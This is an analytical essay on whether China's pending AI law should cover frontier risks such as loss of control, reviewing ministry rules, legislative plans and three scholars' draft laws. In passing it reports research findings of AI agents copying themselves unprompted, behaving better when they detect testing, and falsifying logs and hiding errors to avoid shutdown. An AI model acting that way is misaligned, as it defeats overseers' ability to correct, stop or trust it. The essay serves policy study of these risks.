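# Should China's AI law address frontier risks such as loss of control?

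## China's AI law: what exists and what is still undecided

China has no comprehensive AI law. Ministries govern the technology through separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots and AI companions, and a few older statutes touch on it. The government put a comprehensive law on its agenda in 2023, and officials were still promising one in November 2026. Chinese legal scholars, scientists and officials disagree about what it should contain. It could cover only what regulators already handle (content, data, liability and users' rights), or it could also cover the possibility that the most advanced models cause a catastrophe, and in particular that people lose control of them.

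Frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harm may come from people misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or from the model's own behaviour. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

A Chinese experiment suggests how loss of control might begin. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, would start copying themselves unprompted. In one scenario the load on the system suddenly rose, and in the other the agent's operating resources shrank. More than half of the 21 models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Switching off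 the original agent would leave the copies running. However, the researchers staged both scenarios, and a tendency to self-replicate does not mean that nobody could stop the system. China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI do not require developers to run such tests.

### Who makes which rules

Whether such a duty belongs in a statute depends partly on what the lower levels of Chinese rule-making can achieve without one.

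| Level | Who makes it | What it can do | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National People's Congress (NPC), which is the national legislature, or its Standing Committee | Create crimes, licences and any administrative penalty; fix the powers of state bodies | The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Create licences and fines where no statute has settled the matter | The 2024 regulation on network data security, which touches on training data |
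| Ministry rules | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator, often jointly with other ministries | Place duties on companies, backed by warnings and small fines | The 2023 measures on generative AI |
| National standards | The national standards body; the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the main ones on AI safety | Set out technical requirements; only "mandatory" standards bind by themselves | The 2025 standards on generative AI security |
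| Frameworks and guidelines | TC260 and other bodies | Give advice | TC260's Safety Governance Framework |

Only the legislature, by statute, can create a crime or allow detention. The State Council could issue a regulation requiring companies to obtain a licence before they train a frontier model, if no statute prevented it. The CAC could not impose this requirement through its own rules, because the Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences that way. The State Council can also rearrange its own agencies, but a new regulator with lasting powers to inspect companies and bind other ministries would have a weak legal basis without a statute.

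The gap is clearest in the fines. Where no higher law exists, the State Council caps fines in ministry rules at 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) in most cases and 200,000 yuan in some. The Personal Information Protection Law, a statute, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a company's previous-year turnover. Ministries can partly get around their cap, because violations of the generative AI measures are punished under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. But those statutes deal with networks, data and personal information, and none has a penalty aimed at a company that releases a dangerous model without testing it.

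Some Chinese lawyers want to move the existing duties into higher-ranking law for this reason. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed this in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi said legislators should in time move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment out of ministry rules and into such law, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Zhi was discussing duties that companies already have, and did not ask for new ones on catastrophic risk.

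### What the binding rules demand

The rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which videos or goods a user sees, took effect in March 2022. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. Providers must label generated images, audio and video that could mislead the public. They must also tell customers to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.

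The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, apply to chatbots and similar services that are open to the public in mainland China. Providers must take their training data from lawful sources and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If the service can sway public opinion, they must also complete a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice this filing works much like a licence. The rules on AI companions, which are chatbots with a human-like personality, require providers to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and to guard against emotional dependence, with extra protection for children.

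All of these duties concern services and their users. The generative AI measures exempt a company that trains a very capable model but runs it only on its own premises. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who each led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, described the wider pattern in *Science* in 2025 with co-authors from industry. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they argued that Chinese regulation favours innovation because it focuses on service providers and exempts research and the open release of models. This boundary is sensible for regulating what chatbots tell the public, but it fits loss of control less well, because control could be lost during training or internal use, before the public has access to the model.

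The technical standards reflect the same priorities in more detail. In April 2025 the national standards body published three standards on generative AI security, which took effect that November. The main one covers 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks particular to certain fields. Providers have to test for these risks throughout a model's life, from filtering training data to filtering answers. The standards are officially "recommended", but companies must hand over their keyword libraries and test datasets when they register with the regulator, and Concordia AI concluded in *AI Safety in China* that the standards are mandatory in practice.

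An early preparatory document for the main standard mentioned frontier risks, including deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed these risks before the draft national standard appeared and did not restore them in the final version. They therefore knew of these risks when they left them out of the tests that companies must pass, but their reasons are not on record.

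### The law on the agenda, 2023 to 2026

Each year the State Council publishes a list of the bills it plans to send to the NPC Standing Committee, and the Standing Committee publishes a list of the bills it plans to consider. Both bodies group bills by how ready they are, so the group a bill is in can matter as much as the wording of its entry.

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June 2023. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, first lists 17 bills for submission to the Standing Committee and names the ministry responsible for drafting each one. The "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案) appears lower down, in a long list of bills that the government was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), with no drafting body named. Even the government's most definite promise of an AI law was therefore only for a bill in preparation, but it prompted several groups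 of legal scholars to start work on their own drafts.

The State Council released its next plan on 9 May 2024 (*China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). According to AI Safety in China, the State Council again said a draft AI Law was being prepared for submission.

The State Council's legislative plan for 2025, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), no longer names an AI law. Its only reference to the subject is a call to "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作), which comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after items on copyright and historic towns. The annex lists 16 bills for submission and another 25 in preparation, none of them on AI. "Legislative work" is also a much looser phrase than "draft law", since it could mean a statute, amendments to other statutes or a handful of regulations. The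 government was still interested in AI legislation, since in the same month it published a white paper on national security that called for faster work on it. Zhang Linghan read the new wording as a change of approach rather than a retreat.

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) listed AI in the third and least advanced group of planned legislation, behind 14 bills due for further reading and 23 due for a first reading. This group contained "legislative projects" on matters such as the tax system, illegal behaviour online and the "healthy development of artificial intelligence". The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule deliberation "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). Its *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) kept AI in the same group and repeated that phrase.

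That position is a poor guide to how soon a law will pass, because a preparatory bill can remain pending for years or become law in under two. The telecommunications law was on the State Council's preparatory list in 2023 and on the Standing Committee's in both 2025 and 2026, and it is still pending. The law on Antarctic activities was also in the preparatory group for 2025, but the 2026 plan listed it among the bills up for further reading, and the Standing Committee passed it in November 2026.

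While the comprehensive law was still pending, the Standing Committee added AI to the Cybersecurity Law through a scheduled revision, passed on 28 October 2025. The new Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. In the interview with Legal Daily, Zhi called the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. Concordia AI was less enthusiastic in AI Safety in China, noting that the article sits in the chapter on what the state will support and promote, and creates no new binding obligations for developers. Concordia AI is right about obligations, because regulators can cite Article 20 when they write new rules but cannot fine a company for breaking it.

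Rules for self-driving cars have got further. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law (Zhang and Peng, 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, *People's Daily*). Under the draft, a self-driving car must pass a test of whether it follows the rules of the road, and its owner must register it, before it may drive in public. The draft makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for the car's traffic offences. So the State Council is willing to ask the legislature for a compulsory safety test on an AI system when the danger is familiar and the test is easy to describe, but loss of control does not yet meet either condition.

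Local legislatures are also experimenting with AI regulations. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presented these regulations as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking national rules on AI safety.

Official statements about the comprehensive law became more supportive during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 11 May the State Council published its 2026 plan, in which it promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法), as quoted by Legal Daily. Both "accelerate" and "comprehensive" were new since 2025, and the second word brought back the idea of a single law. The Standing Committee, which would have to pass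 the law, published its own plan on the same day, but kept the phrase "as circumstances allow" and made no commitment on timing.

The old name, "AI Law", reappeared in coverage of a 31 July press conference by Jiang Yi, spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. IThome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported the event under a headline about speeding up the legislation.

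On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法) that would form the main framework of China's AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also mentioned legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. In Caixin's account, Wang mentioned safety in connection with the standards, not the basic law. This was a single remark at a press conference and may mean little, but it is one of the few official hints about where safety rules would go.

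The Standing Committee ended its next session three days later without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that it did pass the corruption law, revise the Water Law and ratify an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China had proposed. The corruption law shows how quickly a bill can move once the leadership wants it, since the Standing Committee had scheduled the bill's first reading for that same year.

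As of early December 2026, China has no comprehensive AI law, and no official draft is publicly known. Nobody outside the drafting process can say whether the law would address loss of control. The full drafts available for public debate come from scholars, including a new one that a group at Zhejiang University published in October 2026.

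## What the scholars' draft laws say about frontier risk

Three groups of Chinese legal scholars published full drafts of an AI law between August 2023 and April 2026, and the Zhejiang University group published another in October. The drafts have no legal force, but legislators may borrow from them. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in 2024 that scholars usually offer two or three drafts before an important law passes. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) drafted a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request, but little of that text survives in the statute that took effect in 2021. Graham Webster described this episode in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum on DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

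Neither the first CASS draft nor the March 2024 draft from the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) uses the phrase "loss of control", though several articles in the drafts come close to the idea. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and the translators of both drafts chose between them case by case, so a clause that mentions "security incidents" in English might also cover a model that escapes human control.

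### The CASS draft

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, led the group that published version 1.0 of the model law in August 2023. Concordia AI organised the full English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft's main tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services (Article 23). A company would need a government permit before it developed or offered anything on the list (Article 24). For everything else, providers would only have to file information with the regulator. Because the permit covers development as well as release, the state could step in before a risky model exists, which the current measures on generative AI do not allow.

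A new regulator, the National AI Office, would write the list and issue the permits (Articles 12 and 23). Applicants would need an emergency plan, "safe and controllable" technical measures and staff with expertise in human supervision, and would have to submit a security assessment (Articles 25 and 26). The office would have 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension (Article 27). If technical improvements later changed the risk, the company would have to apply again (Article 29).

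The draft leaves the contents of the list to the office, which under Article 23 would weigh how important an AI product is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. This test comes almost word for word from the Data Security Law's rule for grading data. It suits data, which does nothing by itself, but it fits loss of control badly because a model that copies itself may cause harm even if nobody has attacked or stolen it. The office could still list frontier models because of their importance or the danger of misuse, but the test gives it no reason to look at how a model behaves when left alone.

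In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI said the draft was unclear about how regulators would draw up the list. Mingli Shi worried that a long or vague list could hold back technical progress. Shi also doubted that a new office would end the rivalry between ministries unless the law gave the office its own powers to investigate and enforce and reduced the powers of existing regulators. Qiheng Chen asked which new AI harms existing laws cannot handle, because the office's purpose would depend on the answer. Loss of control is a plausible answer, though Chen did not propose it.

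Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on. They must manage risks to national security and the public interest, set up an independent body with mostly outside members to supervise development, and publish a yearly social responsibility report. Most of these duties follow Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which imposes similar ones on large internet platforms, so they may not have been written with frontier risk in mind. Zhou Hui made the comparison with platforms explicit in a later article, *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024). Zhou argued that developers are well placed to find and reduce the risks of their own models, but listed serious weaknesses in their efforts, including a shortage of computing power for tests and a bias towards their own interests. The outside body in Article 43 might correct some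 of that bias, although the draft gives it no power to stop a training run.

Article 4 sets out the principle that people must always be able to supervise and control AI. Under Article 50, when a product on the negative list runs by itself, its provider must make sure that people can intervene or take over at any time. Article 42, which lists the extra duties of developers, has no such requirement. A company that only trains and tests a listed model would have to show "safe and controllable" measures to get its permit and assess safety as it went along, but it would have no express duty to make sure that people can intervene or take over.

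Commentators read these clauses in opposite ways. Jason Zhou took Articles 25, 43 and 50 as evidence that Chinese experts were beginning to share foreign experts' concerns about frontier AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, argued that open letters about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, and liked the draft for keeping to immediate problems. On loss of control, the wording fits Costigan's reading better. Self-driving cars and medical devices also need a way for a person to take over, and Article 43 has its roots in platform regulation. Still, Jason Zhou claimed only "a degree of convergence", and the drafters did put foundation models under closer supervision than other AI.

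The CASS group has revised its draft twice. Version 2.0, from April 2024, added rules on intellectual property, including the handling of training data and the protection of AI-generated work, according to Global Times. Version 3.0 followed in March 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the negative list and adds incentives for open-source AI, which Chen had criticised version 1.0 for lacking. It also adds a "safe harbour" that limits companies' liability for generative AI.

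The most useful addition for frontier risk is Article 70 of version 3.0, which protects whistleblowers. According to AI Safety in China, it covers people who report potential major harms, security risks or breaches of the law, such as the deliberate distortion of a safety assessment. Companies and the central government departments in charge of AI would each have to set up reporting channels, and anyone who retaliated would face penalties. This protection matters for loss of control because the first signs may appear in a company's private tests, which regulators do not see. Concordia AI found little else in version 3.0 that refined the earlier safety proposals, and suggested that the drafters may have thought those proposals sufficient.

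### The CUPL draft

Zhang Linghan led the CUPL group, whose members came from seven universities and research institutions. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed no negative list and no new regulator. Existing ministries would supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 to 60). A company would need a licence only if another law or regulation required one (Article 49).

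The strictest duties apply to "critical AI". Article 50 lists three kinds: AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". Other laws and regulations could add more. Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, told Global Times that the group had deliberately regulated only this category, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans some uses outright. Cheng presented the draft as more favourable to industry.

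The reference to computing power is the closest any of the drafts comes to a threshold for frontier models, but the draft gives no number. It also doesn't say whether a model has to meet all three measures. If all three are required, a very capable model would fall outside the category until it had enough users, however dangerous it was in the laboratory.

A company with critical AI would have to assess its risks at least once a year, report to the regulator and keep an emergency plan (Articles 54 and 56). The draft would allow the company to interrupt the system's operation in an emergency, but would not require it to. Regulators could inspect and test critical AI at random (Article 62). They would grade AI systems by the harm they may cause (Article 61). This grading test has no clause about attack or theft, so it covers harm from a model's own behaviour more easily than the CASS test.

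Article 77 comes closest to technical AI safety research. It would require developers of general AI to make it safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator. Value alignment means training a model so that its goals and conduct match what people want. The translators note that the Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could think as broadly as a human. Article 94 defines the term as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that people can apply in multiple fields. Today's leading chatbots arguably fit this definition, so Article 77 would probably apply to existing models. Article 77 sets out no consequences for a model that fails its assessment.

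Article 95 of the CUPL draft excludes AI scientific research and "free and open-source AI" from the law altogether. Article 90 exempts the provider of an open-source foundation model from joint liability when others misuse it, even if the provider knew. The draft would thus put into law the exemptions that Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and their co-authors described in *Science*.

In the talk *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI nonetheless judged that both the CASS and CUPL drafts contain several provisions relevant to frontier safety. Article 77 of the CUPL draft supports this view of that draft, but Article 95 weakens it considerably because many of China's most capable models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

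### The Nanjing draft

Scholars at Nanjing University Law School published their "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the CASS and CUPL drafts, according to Concordia AI in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026). It is deliberately short because the lead author, Chen Kun, wants a basic law that sets out principles, alongside other statutes, including one on risk. Article 2 leaves the details to lower-ranking rules.

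The draft sorts AI by risk. Article 25 prohibits uses that harm national security, support terrorism, seriously violate human dignity, manipulate minors, or discriminate against or monitor people unlawfully on a large scale. Article 26 lists three kinds of high-risk activity. The first covers AI that could affect interests such as life, safety, major property or fundamental rights. The second covers AI used in settings such as critical infrastructure, courts, schools, banks or hospitals. The third covers systems that may trigger "systemic risk" through their capabilities for large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for realistic synthetic media), social mobilisation or cross-border diffusion.

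Most of that list seems to reflect worry about AI's effect on public opinion. But "systemic risk" is a broad term, and a model that copies itself to servers abroad could count as cross-border diffusion. Articles 29 to 36 set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. Concordia AI noted that the draft is much less comprehensive than the EU's AI Act and is meant to give more specific regulations a common legal basis.

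### A self-copying model under each draft

Suppose a company is testing a general-purpose model before release, and the model copies itself to another server without permission, as models tended to do in the Shanghai AI Lab's staged scenarios. The company still wants to publish the model's weights.

| | CASS draft 1.0 | CUPL draft | Nanjing draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need permission to publish? | Only if the model is on the negative list | No, unless another law requires a licence | Probably left to later rules |
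| Who decides? | The National AI Office, for listed models | The company, though ministries can inspect critical AI | Probably left to later rules |
| Highest fine on the company | 4% of the previous year's revenue for acting without a permit; 50 million yuan or 4% for other serious breaches | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches | None mentioned in Concordia AI's summary |

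A company needs a permit both to develop and to publish a model on the CASS negative list. The office that issues the permits could refuse one to a company whose model copies itself, on the ground that the company lacks "safe and controllable" measures.

If the model is not on the list, the company must fix the defect immediately (Article 34), but nobody has to approve the release. The company would file a self-assessment within ten working days after launch (Article 44). By then thousands of people could have downloaded the weights, and the company could not get them back. The office could order a halt sooner if it found a significant risk (Article 54), but it might not learn of the test result in time. Under Article 34, providers must report security incidents to the government, but developers need only tell the providers. Before release there may be no provider, and the draft does not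 specify whether self-copying in a test counts as an incident. The whistleblower clause in version 3.0 would help here, since an employee could report the result directly.

The fines in version 1.0 also have a gap. Article 33 requires security testing before release, but the general penalties in Article 61 cover only Articles 34 to 51. The omission may be accidental, because Article 63 also cites the wrong article for the permit requirement. A regulator could try to use the separate duties on risk management and safety evaluation (Articles 38 and 39) to punish a company that skipped its tests.

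The company's best argument under the CUPL draft is that Article 95 exempts it because its tests are research and the model will be free and open-source. A regulator could answer that the model is not open-source until the company publishes it, and that product testing is not scientific research. If the regulator is right, the company must assess the risks before release (Article 42), report the copying if it amounts to a major incident (Article 43) and submit its assessment of the model (Article 77). Publishing without fixing the problem might then breach the duty to make general AI safe. It is unclear from the draft which reading is right. The draft also does not define "open-source", so a model whose licence restricts commercial use, for instance, might not qualify.

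The exemption creates an odd incentive to give away the model's weights rather than sell access to it. A company that sold access through a website would have all the duties for general AI, and people harmed by the model could seek punitive damages if the company had known of a significant danger and ignored it (Article 89). If the company gave the weights away, it could claim that the law didn't apply, even though it could never recall them.

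Even a company clearly covered by the rules might pay much less than the maximum. Both drafts start with a warning and an order to correct the problem, allow a fine of up to one million yuan if the company refuses, and reserve larger fines for serious cases. Both also let regulators reduce or waive penalties for companies with effective compliance programmes.

The prohibitions in Article 25 of the Nanjing draft concern what people do with AI, so they don't cover the example, in which the model acted without instructions. The company's activity might be high-risk under Article 26, but the consequences would depend largely on later rules. Ministries cannot create licences, so any permit requirement would have to come from the State Council or a statute, perhaps the separate statute on risk that Chen wants.

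### How close the wording comes to loss of control

Two articles in the CASS draft directly address human control. Article 4 states a general principle, and breaking it carries no fine. The regulator could fine a company for breaking Article 50, on human takeover, but that article applies only to providers of listed products that are already running. In the CUPL draft, Article 9 requires human supervision and Article 77 requires value alignment, which is a way to prevent loss of control. Article 77 is the only clause in either draft that points to a technical cause of loss of control.

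The other relevant clauses are general. Regulators could stretch "security incident", "risks to national security" or, in the Nanjing draft, "systemic risk" to cover a model that resists shutdown. The CASS office could put frontier models on its negative list, and the ministries under the CUPL draft could set a computing threshold that covers them. Each step would need a later decision by officials who already regard loss of control as a danger. Neither the first CASS draft nor the CUPL draft requires a company to test for self-copying, deception or resistance to shutdown, and neither specifies a test result that would bar a model from release.

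## The arguments for and against writing loss of control into the law

The Chinese scientists and governance scholars who warn most often about loss of control tend to address other governments and the United Nations, and most of them are not asking for a statute. The calls for a statute come from lawyers, who mostly want one for other reasons, such as settling liability or making clear which ministry is in charge.

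### Who has asked for what

Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft, has made the most direct case for a statute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised an essay in which Zhou urged China to pass a comprehensive law soon, covering AI systems from design and training to retirement. Zhou rejected the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou argued that the existing mix of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations suffers from weak enforcement and unclear authority.

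The essay also discussed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Zhou cited leading scientists who fear that such a system could threaten human survival if its goals differed from ours. Zhou therefore wanted a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This was a small part of the essay, and Zhou listed it among the measures that should follow a comprehensive law, so even Zhou, its main advocate, might leave it out of the first version.

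Li Shuguang, dean of the law school at Tianjin University, called in September 2026 for faster work on an "AI Basic Law", according to Chen Bin's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). Li was speaking about markets, property and liability, but also wanted the law to include two things that a rule on frontier models would need: a way to identify risks by what a system can do as well as by where people use it, and ways to authorise, record and control what AI agents do.

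Support among legal experts for a comprehensive AI law may have weakened. In 2024 the editors of Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' symposium *人工智能法* wrote that the mainstream view among scholars had become that China should speed up AI legislation. By late 2025 Zhou acknowledged that lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive law yet.

Zeng Yi, a computer scientist and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has focused on international agreement. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction, because people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report warned of threats to international security "and even human survival", including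 loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. It proposed shared safety tests, cross-border warnings and emergency protocols under the UN, including ways to suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment.

Concordia AI thought the report could influence the CAC, but noted that official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. By March 2026, Zeng was leading another report on frontier AI, and Xue Lan was among the advisers at the meeting, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

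Xue, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In an interview with People's Daily around the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society. Xue called loss of control "the most concerning one" and said it had already begun to emerge. Xue described AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers as "a stage that must be avoided". Xue called advance preparation essential but did not ask for a statute. Xue's position amounts to a call for regulation in general and international cooperation.

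According to Pekingnology's summary, Xiao Qian, a colleague of Xue's at Tsinghua, argues that the AI race between the United States and China must balance security with openness. This argument concerns relations between the two countries and doesn't depend on a Chinese statute.

Concordia AI mostly describes the debate and has left its public position on a statute open. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, does make judgments, for instance calling it surprising that a Chinese safety report left out biological and chemical risks, but its issues on the draft laws and legislative plans do not recommend that the law cover loss of control. Concordia is more active outside legislation. It tests models, its staff have worked on safety proposals for AI that develops AI, and it has joined a new AI safety working group at TC260, a standards committee, according to the newsletter.

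### Turning a red line into a legal duty

Xue and Zeng have also put their names to something more specific. In March 2024 they and other Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement with Western colleagues at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It set out five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
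- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

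The lines on copying, power and deception deal most directly with loss of control. The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to adopt matching requirements across countries. They asked for both domestic regulation and international agreement, but left open whether the domestic regulation should be set out in a statute.

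If Chinese legislators tried to turn the red line on AI systems copying themselves into law, they might require the developer of any model above a certain threshold to test whether it copies itself without permission, report the result, and hold back a model that fails. Each part of such a clause would need more detail than the red line provides.

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But whether an agent can copy itself also depends on the tools and permissions its developer gives it. The tendency to self-copy was common among the models the Shanghai AI Lab tested, so a threshold that caught only the two or three largest models could miss much of the problem. A capability threshold would match the danger more closely, but the regulator would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it.

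The test is harder to write. Read literally, the red line forbids a model's *ability* to copy itself, which could rule out any agent that can run commands on a server holding its own weights. A workable law would probably test whether the model copies itself without permission. It would have to specify the scenario, the number of attempts and what counts as a copy, which might be one that keeps running after someone shuts off the original.

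Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. Researchers at Fudan University found this in *Evaluation Faking*, and more capable models did it more, according to AI Safety in China. Passing a test would then be the weakest evidence of safety for the most capable models, which are the ones scientists worry about most. Inspectors might need to choose their own tests and read the model's reasoning, so the law would have to give them access.

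Someone must also have the authority to act on the result. The CAC already makes companies file details of their algorithms, so it could plausibly start registering frontier models through its own rules. A power to veto training or release amounts to a licensing power, so the State Council or the legislature would have to grant it.

The law would need one penalty for skipping or falsifying the test and a heavier one for releasing a model that failed. Fines as small as those in ministry rules would hardly deter a large developer. For an open-weight model, the law would have to require the test before the weights are published.

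### How likely the danger is, and how soon

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has made the most systematic argument for putting other risks first. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks by chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they do limited damage but happen often. It rated loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence "medium-low" because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, as Concordia AI reported.

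It is reasonable for regulators to spend more time on other harms than on loss of control, since other harms are easier to find. When CAICT tested 15 Chinese coding models, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. But CAICT has not dismissed loss of control. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a second CAICT report listed "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of fast-developing models.

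However, CAICT's ranking method arguably penalizes loss of control twice for the same reason. It lowers the risk's score because the technology is immature and again because harm looks unlikely in the near term, which is nearly always true of an immature technology. CAICT also tied the risk to artificial general intelligence, but an agent could copy itself or resist shutdown without being as broadly capable as a person.

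Some newer evidence makes the low ranking harder to defend. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved at rates above 65 per cent, according to AI Safety in China. Agents facing possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The tasks were artificial, and none of this evidence shows that a model has permanently escaped human control. But regulators can already study some of the behaviour that could lead to that.

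Zhang Linghan, who led the CUPL draft, would probably want more than that before legislating. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) described China's rules as responses to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". China regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and AI companions after each had begun to cause public concern. If a laboratory result counts as observing the risk of loss of control, Zhang's principle could support a narrow duty to test for it. If regulators must wait for an accident outside the laboratory, the principle rules out such a duty for now.

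Xue's side replies that "new problems cannot be addressed by relying on past experience". Regulators could watch deepfakes spread and then require labels, but a serious loss of control might leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards. The best counterargument is that China can legislate quickly when its leaders want to, as it did with the law on cross-border corruption. But preparation also requires inspectors and reliable tests, which would take longer to put in place than a law and which the legislature could not create by a vote in an emergency.

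Another objection comes from *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, which warns against legislation driven by "risk anxiety". It argues that people who want early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat different risks as if they would all arrive at once, and ignore differences in what systems can do and where people use them. This is a good objection to a law that lists many AI dangers and attaches the same duties to each. It is weaker against a duty that applies only to the most capable models, because such a duty already distinguishes between systems by capability.

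### Whether a statute would go out of date

In April 2026, two state media articles opposed a unified AI law. Between them, they argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology, AI Safety in China reported. Chen Jidong raised the same worry in the title of *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (2026).

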